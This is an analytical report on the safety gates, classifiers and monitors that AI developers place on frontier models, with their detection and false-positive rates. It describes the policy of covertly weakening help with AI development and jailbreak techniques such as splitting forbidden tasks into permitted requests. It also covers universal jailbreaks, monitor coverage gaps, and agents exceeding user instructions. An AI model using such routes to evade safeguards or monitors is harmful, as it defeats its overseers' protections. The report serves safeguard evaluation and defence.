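These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary use does. Vals AI's results show that the gates affect science questions much more than others. Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 74.92% when they counted as failures. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for that difference, so the gates must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. Biologists would hardly ever reach Fable 5, although users with no interest in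 science might never notice the gates.

The 35% figure for Agents' Last Exam is less certain. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be about 21%. The reported rate is 22.0%, which is consistent with Opus 4.8 taking over about 15% of them. The testers may have counted refusals and completed fallbacks differently.

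Even a visible fallback can be easy to miss. Anthropic's apps showed a notice, but its programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. ARC Prize, which keeps its reasoning test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests under that policy.

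### A gate that users could not see

Anthropic first chose to limit Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models in a way users would not notice. The model would still answer, but the system would make its help less effective by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector, or applying light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights. Anthropic's examples of the affected work were systems for a model's initial training, software for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic replaced the *System Card* passage describing this approach two days after launch, but Ready (2026) quotes it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

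Anthropic imposed the restriction to keep Fable 5 from speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a gate would also hold back the companies most willing to ignore that ban.

Accounts differ on how much use the hidden gate would have affected. Ready gives 0.03% of developers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which gave about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the gate would have weakened 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who together sent 1% of all traffic, it would have weakened 3%.

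Ready runs a small travel app and trained the model that ranks its search results. If Claude gave a poor answer about such a model, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden gate had acted. Techniques that only AI laboratories used a few years ago are now common in ordinary software, so ordinary work could easily trigger a gate meant for frontier research.

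Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism from open-model researchers and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would still advance and one company would hold more power. His objection applies equally to visible limits.

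Anthropic reversed the policy by June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as other flagged requests already did. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model for such work, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. The gate's visibility may be one reason. People who can't see when a gate acts can't easily search for requests that get past it, so an operator can set a hidden gate to act on a narrower range of requests. Once the gate is visible, the operator may need a wider safety margin to get the same protection.

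But hiding a gate also makes its mistakes hard for the operator to find. Users can't report a false positive if they mistake it for an ordinary bad answer, and outside testers can't count it. The fallback rates above could be measured only because the other gates left a record.

### A bypass and an 18-day suspension

Soon after launch, a hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A report from researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. They had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

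On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its later tests supported the claim that little harm had occurred. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists eight models that could reproduce the exploit, all weaker or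 older than Fable 5, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of its concern. Outsiders can only infer the reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for worry. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Fable 5 produced in this report, but not that the same technique would fail on a harder target, where Fable 5's greater skill would matter. Writing exploits is also on Anthropic's own list of what the gate should block, so the part of the bypass that produced exploit code went beyond the safety margin. Anthropic's June 12 statement had mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

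A wider criticism is that a classifier leaves the dangerous ability in place. The model underlying Fable 5 can do everything Mythos 5 can, so an attacker who gets past its gate gains far more than one who gets past a weaker model's. A gate also offers no protection once the weights are stolen. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It did not think such states were prioritising this.

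Removing the ability from the weights would also require Anthropic to maintain two different models, because the defenders who use Mythos 5 need that ability. With a gate, Anthropic can give vetted users more access to a single model. The gate is also only one of Anthropic's safeguards.

The public evidence shows little harm, so an 18-day suspension looks disproportionate. That judgment rests almost entirely on Anthropic's account, and the government may have had information it didn't publish.

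### What the repair cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still reply, but Anthropic says these replies aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

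The 99% figure is a detection rate for one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the gate would handle a variation designed to evade the new classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the repair would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Reports of a drop in Fable 5's debugging scores come from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor ran its own benchmarks before and after the suspension.

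| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from operating data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional work by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall software score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from telemetry, the logs and measurements that running software produces.

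Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how many tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the debugging tasks as on the software benchmark overall, about four-fifths of them would have had to fall back for Fable 5 to lose 19 points. If blocked tasks counted as failures instead, blocking 28% would be enough. A count of fallbacks would help show whether the classifier caused the whole drop.

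If the gate blocked debugging or log analysis, it was blocking work that Anthropic wanted to allow. Both are on the list of benign uses that Anthropic published soon after Fable 5 returned.

### A four-part scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's finding was partly about how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. Anthropic proposed a scale that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on four questions. It was developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and invited comments on a draft.

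| Part | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Existing tools do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks does the technique work on? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
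| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain it? | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

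Measuring against existing tools makes sense, since an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking one model for something another provides without a jailbreak. But the result depends on which outputs the reviewers have seen. Anthropic says Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so it would probably score CJS-0, regardless of how easy it was to copy or how many codebases it worked on. Reviewers who think the technique could expose harder vulnerabilities would need to test it on some before giving it that score. The scale is most useful if someone other than the model's developer can run those tests.

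Anthropic promised to start deploying a preliminary fix for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new one cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 should now answer questions on topics such as lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

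The developers rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier rather than only moving its threshold. Anthropic had expected the broad classifier to block many harmless questions, such as one about a blood test, and had accepted those false positives to release the model sooner.

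The announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That is weaker evidence than a detection rate, and the difference matters because the company says a miss in biology could be catastrophic. The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, justified or not. The old classifier stopped almost everything to do with biology, so most of the eliminated fallbacks were probably false positives, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through as well.

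### Fable 5.1 and what it now allows

In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity gates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, any user can now look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it.

Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a codebase. In June this contributed to a suspension, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique. By September the company had made vulnerability finding available to everyone but still blocked exploit writing. This fits its argument that the bypass had mostly exposed ordinary defensive work. It also means that the company changed its judgment of what counts as harmful within three months, so detection rates measured against the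 old and new definitions can't be compared directly.

Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, but it also expects significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the company changed both the classifier and the list of permitted uses. In Anthropic's tests on defensive coding, Fable 5.1 blocked much less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

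Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, even though Opus 5 is newer. One possible reason is that Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of trials in the Firefox test, about six times Opus 4.8's rate. A fallback model provides protection only while it is weak at the dangerous task, so an operator who upgrades it automatically can undo much of the gate's benefit.

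Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was a permitted repair of a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into defensive or educational requests, such as asking for a fix and then for a test of that fix. Anthropic's policy allows each of those requests individually, so a gate that checks requests one at a time would comply with the policy if it let them through.

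## What other deployed systems show

OpenAI also guards its models with a cascade, but its first stage screens for subject matter rather than harm. In the version that launched with GPT-5, a fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biology. If it does, a second, reasoning model assigns the content to a threat category and decides whether the user may see it. A student's question about a toxin would reach the second stage, which should let a general explanation through.

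### How much OpenAI's monitor catches

OpenAI gave figures for each stage in its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. Recall is the detection rate.

| Stage | What it had to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The monitor's test set included borderline cases between high and low risk, as well as jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor's 83.8% recall therefore probably understates the share of ordinary misuse it would catch. Multiplying the two stages' recalls gives about 80% for the whole cascade, but this is only a rough estimate because the stages had different tasks.

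By July 2026 the system covered cybersecurity too, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives recall for the two stages together.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks made independent errors, overall recall would be 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The reported figures are lower, so the checks often miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer adds less than one percentage point to recall.

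The examples came from borderline live traffic, cases supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic conversations, and experts validated them. The card gives no precision or false positive rate for this test, but it reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. This is probably because OpenAI now blocks more borderline work. If all of the blocked activity were harmful by an unchanged definition, the old safeguards could have caught at most a tenth of it.

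OpenAI also added activation classifiers to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. When a classifier fires, the answer pauses for a separate check and resumes if the check finds nothing harmful. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for OpenAI's next flagship model, released in September.

SecureBio, an outside group that tests biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, on BioTIER, a mix of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the safeguarded model refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI measured a much higher recall, 94.8%, for its monitor. Both figures can be right because the two tests used different prompts and different definitions of what to block.

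With GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's figure rose to 82.9%, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. In the bell-curve model, the older safeguard could have detected about 86% with a threshold low enough to stop 4.7% of benign requests. Because the 99% is rounded, that prediction could be anywhere from 82% to 91%. The newer system therefore looks more cautious on this test, rather than better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

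### Rerouting to an older model

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, could be rerouted to the less capable GPT-5.2 if they looked like cyber misuse. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and warned that automated systems could mistake legitimate security work for misuse. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice when the system rerouted a request.

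Some users found out from their logs that they had been rerouted to another model. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber describes the tool becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon in February. The log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered but didn't show why. A bug reportedly caused some wrongful flags around that time, and moving the threshold would not fix a bug of that kind.

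Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes a stricter level at which OpenAI reroutes everything an account sends after repeated flags. The user then has to verify their identity or wait. Developers had reported dozens of false positives on the project's public issue tracker. These reports show that mistakes happened, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many requests went through correctly.

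An account-level trigger concentrates errors on specialists. Suppose an account loses access to the better model after three flags. A programmer whose harmless requests trigger the gate 0.05% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of reaching three flags in 500 requests. For a security engineer with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is about 88%. (Both figures assume independent errors.)

People flagged this way may not learn why. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one developer complains that a warning received during ordinary work on business software didn't identify the prompt or the rule involved. OpenAI lets users report a mistaken block but says these reports don't immediately lift checks on the account.

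In March 2026, OpenAI announced that with GPT-5.4 it no longer rerouted to a weaker model for cybersecurity, and instead blocked single messages and took measures against accounts. Vaughan still described the rerouting at the end of April, so it may have continued for the older model. With GPT-5.6, ChatGPT and Codex let users easily retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, so users choose the fallback and know which model is answering.

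Rewording a gate's instructions can also change how it behaves. Vaughan (2026) reports that a July 9 update to the prompt of Codex's automatic reviewer made the reviewer treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Replaying stored harmless actions, as Shire and Kim recommend after a model update, would probably have caught the problem before release.

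### Gemini, and gates that customers set themselves

Google DeepMind says that its research on probes informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The paper by Kramár and colleagues gives error rates on test prompts, but not the share of live traffic flagged or the false positive rate among real users, so outsiders know very little about how the probes affect Gemini's users.

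Many companies run their own gates. Anyone who installs an open guard model such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard can choose the threshold τ, and large cloud providers sell content filters with adjustable strength. No single block rate can describe such a product, because customers have different traffic and may choose different settings. A benchmark run at the default setting measures only one point on the curve, possibly a poor one, as with the two guard models in *SEA-SafeguardBench*.

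Customers are well placed to set the false positive rate because they have the traffic it depends on. But a small firm may not have enough hand-checked requests to confirm that the safeguard meets a strict limit, and few firms have a collection of realistic attacks. A customer who raises the threshold τ after complaints will see the complaints stop, but will have no comparable signal of the additional attacks the safeguard misses.

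### Traffic that the gate never scores

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that some of OpenAI's internal training runs were not monitored when its testing began. A gate can't act on an input it never receives, however good its scorer and threshold are. If a share k of harmful traffic passes through a gate with detection rate D, the gate catches

k · D

of all harm. With k at 90% and D at 95%, that is 85.5%, and even a perfect scorer could only raise it to 90%. Attackers who know of an unguarded route will use it, so k can be much lower than the share of ordinary traffic that the gate covers.

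A safeguard's coverage can depend on which interface a customer uses. GPT-6 Astra's second monitor looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one of its older programming interfaces because, OpenAI says, the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another interface, the monitor can send an alert about some requests but can't link them into one task or pause the conversation. It also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes.

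Privacy agreements affect coverage too. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI automatically blocked high-risk cybersecurity messages from customers whose data it had promised not to store, unless they had joined its programme for vetted defenders. In other cases it relied on monitoring and later action against malicious users. This division makes sense because an operator that keeps no records cannot go back and find what it missed. But a detection rate measured on one product may not hold for another that runs the same model.

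### How operators estimate misses

An operator can count blocks exactly because each one leaves a record. Misses are harder to count because they look like any other answer. Someone has to find the harmful exchanges that the gate passed, and a tool that could do this reliably would make a better gate.

One method is to plant attacks and count how many the gate stops. OpenAI's recall figures come from such a test, as does the 89% that Anthropic reports for dangerous commands planted in Claude Code sessions. The result depends on where the attacks come from. Attacks that an older monitor missed make a new monitor look worse than it is on ordinary misuse. If the set comes from misuse that investigators have found, it leaves out whatever they overlooked, which is probably the hardest to detect.

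Operators can also review stored traffic with more time and larger models than a live gate allows. Most misses are too rare to find in a small random sample, so reviewers may read a larger share of the traffic that scored just below τ. To estimate the total number of misses, they then have to adjust for the different sampling rates. Suppose they read 10% of the traffic just below τ and 0.1% of the rest, and find four harmful exchanges in the first group and one in the second. Each of the four represents 10 exchanges and the one represents 1,000, so the estimate is 1,040 misses, 1,000 of which are based on a single exchange.

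OpenAI predicts a new model's behaviour before release by having it rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations, then labelling the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. The predictions are for the model without its gates, so they estimate how much harm the gates will have to catch. The automatic labels are less reliable for rare behaviour, such as help with weapons.

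A third approach compares two detectors. If one catches A harmful cases, the other catches B, and M appear on both lists, the estimated total is

A · B / M,

provided that the detectors make independent errors. OpenAI's cybersecurity figures show what happens when they don't. For every 100 harmful conversations, the prompt check catches 74.9, the answer check catches 79.8, and at least one of them catches 80.6, so 74.1 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 80.7. An operator who trusted it would conclude that almost nothing had got through, although the system missed 19.4 of the 100.

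Outside testers can find misses that the operator didn't think to test for. In tests of GPT-5, participants on Gray Swan's platform submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten examples from each. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. Even if the 58 had been a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had more information about the safeguards, found a jailbreak that got past every layer of the same system.

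The institute's results for GPT-5.6 were worse. In every round of testing up to launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to weaken the model's abilities. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see how it labelled each attempt, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

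OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when it used the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and this fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack. The tasks can take hundreds of steps, so the safeguards could block each attempt at many points. Developers therefore can't rely on other jailbreaks to reduce a model's ability the way disguised science questions did in tests by Cunningham and colleagues.

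### What the operators publish

The table lists these figures beside those Anthropic has published for its own gates. The Gemini row describes a research probe, which may differ from the probes Google runs in its products.

| System | Requests stopped in real use | Unit | Harm detected | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons classifiers | 0.05% | Queries | No rate given; one serious weakness found | 198,000 queries from paid attackers |
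| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions | 99.3% (cybersecurity gate) | 410 attempts at writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions | Tool calls | 83% | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Not in the card | None | 83.8% (second stage, biology) | Earlier misses and borderline cases |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Not in the card | None | 94.8% biology, 80.6% cybersecurity | Difficult real and synthetic examples |
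| Google, Gemini probe | Not in the paper | None | 97.6% of published jailbreaks, 57.5% of new attacks | Prompts about cyberattacks |

These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's 80.6% comes from deliberately hard cases, and Fable 5's 99.3% comes from a benchmark that consists entirely of exploit writing and gives the gate many turns in which to act. The Claude Code row is the only one whose false positive and detection rates both come from real use. Its detection rate is based on 52 cases, and the harm being detected is an agent exceeding its instructions, which is easier to find in logs than a careful attacker.
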